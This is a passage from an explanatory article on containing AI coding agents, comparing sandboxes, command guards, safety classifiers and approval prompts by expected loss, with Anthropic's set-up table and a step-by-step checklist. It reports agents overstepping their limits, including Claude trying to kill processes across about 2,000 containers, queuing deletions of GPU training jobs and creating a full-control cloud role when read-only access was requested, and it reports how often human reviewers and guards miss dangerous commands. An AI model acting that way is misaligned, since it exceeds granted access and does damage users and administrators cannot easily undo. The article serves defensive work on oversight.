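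Stating the task's limits in the prompt can also reduce h. Qu and colleagues, whose benchmark Rashidi cited, found that omitting such a statement raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model they compared in this way. They consider such statements a flaw in a benchmark because the agent can match its actions to the text without working out the limits for itself, but a developer has no reason to mind that. The choice of harness also matters. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in at most 4.5 per cent of runs, while the other three harnesses each did so in at least 5.4 per cent.

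### Administering live systems

An agent that repairs a live database has to reach the database, so r is close to 100 per cent. If r is 90 per cent and the guard misses 17 per cent, the sandbox leaves $18.00 of expected loss per task and the guard leaves $3.40, so the guard is the better choice even if the sandbox is free. But requests to tidy up shared systems resemble those that Ji and colleagues tested. At the 81 per cent miss rate they found, the guard leaves $16.20, and neither method helps much.

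The better approach is to reduce L. A backup that the agent's credential can't delete might turn a $20,000 loss into a $2,000 one, which would cut the expected loss by 90 per cent with either method. Narrow credentials also help, because an agent can often investigate a fault with read-only access, and a person can then grant permission to change one table or one server for the repair.

Approval prompts work best when they are rare, because Anthropic's testers grew less careful after dozens of them. An administrator could let the agent investigate freely, then review its whole repair plan and approve only the few commands that change the live system. This seems more promising than approving every command, although nobody has tested it on live systems.

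A classifier is still useful as a second check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode by default blocks live deployments, database migrations and commands such as `terraform destroy`, which removes whole sets of servers and networks. Anthropic says the classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 containers in one long session. In the same session, Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In another case, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to create a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does.

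When an agent does ordinary coding on an administrator's laptop and the task doesn't involve the live systems that the laptop can reach, a sandbox without credentials for those systems can keep r low, as the University of Cambridge team intends.

### Desktop work by people who don't read commands

For someone using an agent to sort invoices or prepare a presentation, the choice depends mainly on how often their own review misses a harmful command. Anyone who can't read the commands they are asked to approve will miss nearly all the harmful ones, so Anthropic advises administrators to set a boundary for these users that is always on and allows no exceptions.

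Isolation also takes the user little effort, because Claude Cowork comes with its virtual machine already configured. The user mainly has to wait for it to start and choose which folder to connect. Connecting a copy of this month's invoices puts far less at risk than connecting the whole desktop, and the user can see why without technical knowledge. Remote accounts need separate care, because a virtual machine doesn't protect an inbox that the user has connected to the agent.

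### Tasks tied to one machine or account

When a task depends on a particular device, program or set of personal settings, the choice depends on how much isolation would disrupt the work, which can be a lot. Docker, for example, warns that its sandboxes don't pick up the user's personal Claude Code settings from the host, only those in the project. In WSL2, the Linux environment on Windows, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't start Windows programs such as PowerShell, so Anthropic suggests running those commands outside the sandbox.

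Each exemption lowers C but raises r. If a program only needs to save files in one extra folder, as some package managers and server tools do, giving it access to that folder is safer than exempting it from the sandbox. Exemptions can also weaken a company's policy. In June 2026, administrators could make the sandbox compulsory but couldn't stop developers from adding to the list of exempted commands.

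Access to accounts raises r in the same way, as Scott Logic warns. If most of the task's important actions need an exemption or a powerful login, a guard makes more sense, with a permission prompt for the few actions that are hard to undo.

### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic publishes a table of common set-ups for Claude Code, which starts from how the user wants to work:

| Goal | Starting point | Isolation needed |
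| --- | --- | --- |
| Review every action | Manual mode | None |
| See fewer prompts without a classifier | Manual mode with the command sandbox | The command sandbox |
| Work hands-off | Auto mode | None, though a sandbox adds protection |
| Run fixed commands in CI | A mode that permits only listed tools | None beyond what the CI system provides |
| Run unattended with permission checks off | A container or similar environment | A container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime |

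The effort of setting up isolation is one part of C. A companion guide from Anthropic rates this effort as minimal for the command sandbox on a Mac and low on Linux, low for the sandbox runtime, medium to high for containers, and high for virtual machines. Cloud sessions need no set-up but require a subscription.

The guidance is consistent with the break-even rule for unattended work with no checks, where m is 1. Recommending the command sandbox for everyday work also makes sense, because it adds so little overhead.

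A container is a safer starting point for unfamiliar code than Manual mode with no isolation, which Anthropic recommends in its table for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". Anthropic's own testers missed about 86 per cent of dangerous commands. An expert reviewing a few commands would probably do much better, but would still have trouble with a harmless-looking command that runs a stranger's script.

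Anthropic's pages also differ in how much they emphasise isolation for auto mode. The table lists auto mode as needing no isolation. The engineering account from May 2026 calls auto mode a layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and the companion guide recommends a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime for unattended work in auto mode. The advice is consistent if the table's entry is meant for sessions someone is watching, but a reader who consults only the table could easily miss that. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make its product easy to start using, and Scott Logic observes that the default settings seem to favour ease of use.

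### Choosing by what the task must touch

A user can make most of these decisions without estimating every term, by starting with what the agent needs:

1. List the files, credentials, hosts and devices that the task requires. Leave everything else out of the agent's reach if that is easy to do. If the company that runs the model must not see a file, make sure the agent can't read it, because a sandbox doesn't change what the agent sends to the model.
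2. Work out the worst loss possible with the items on the list. If it would be unbearable, reduce it with a copy, a separate backup or a narrower credential. If that isn't possible, a person should make the dangerous change.
3. If the list includes a live system, use a guard and have a person approve the changes to that system. Add a sandbox if the computer holds other things worth protecting.
4. If the agent will handle strangers' code or text, or work with nobody watching, put the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. Block unlisted hosts where the task allows it.
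5. For other work, keep a guard on and add the command sandbox if it takes only minutes to set up. Block its access to stored keys.
6. If the sandbox stops a necessary command, grant the specific folder or host it needs. Exempt the command only if that fails, and require approval each time it runs.

To clean up the developer's project and get its tests to pass, an agent needs the code, the test tools and perhaps a package registry. It doesn't need the SSH and cloud keys or the database credential, so the developer can block them. The worst remaining loss is the day's uncommitted code, which the developer can protect by committing it and pushing it to another server. A guard and the command sandbox are enough if the developer wrote the project and stays at the desk, but an agent left running overnight belongs in a container with its own copy of the code.
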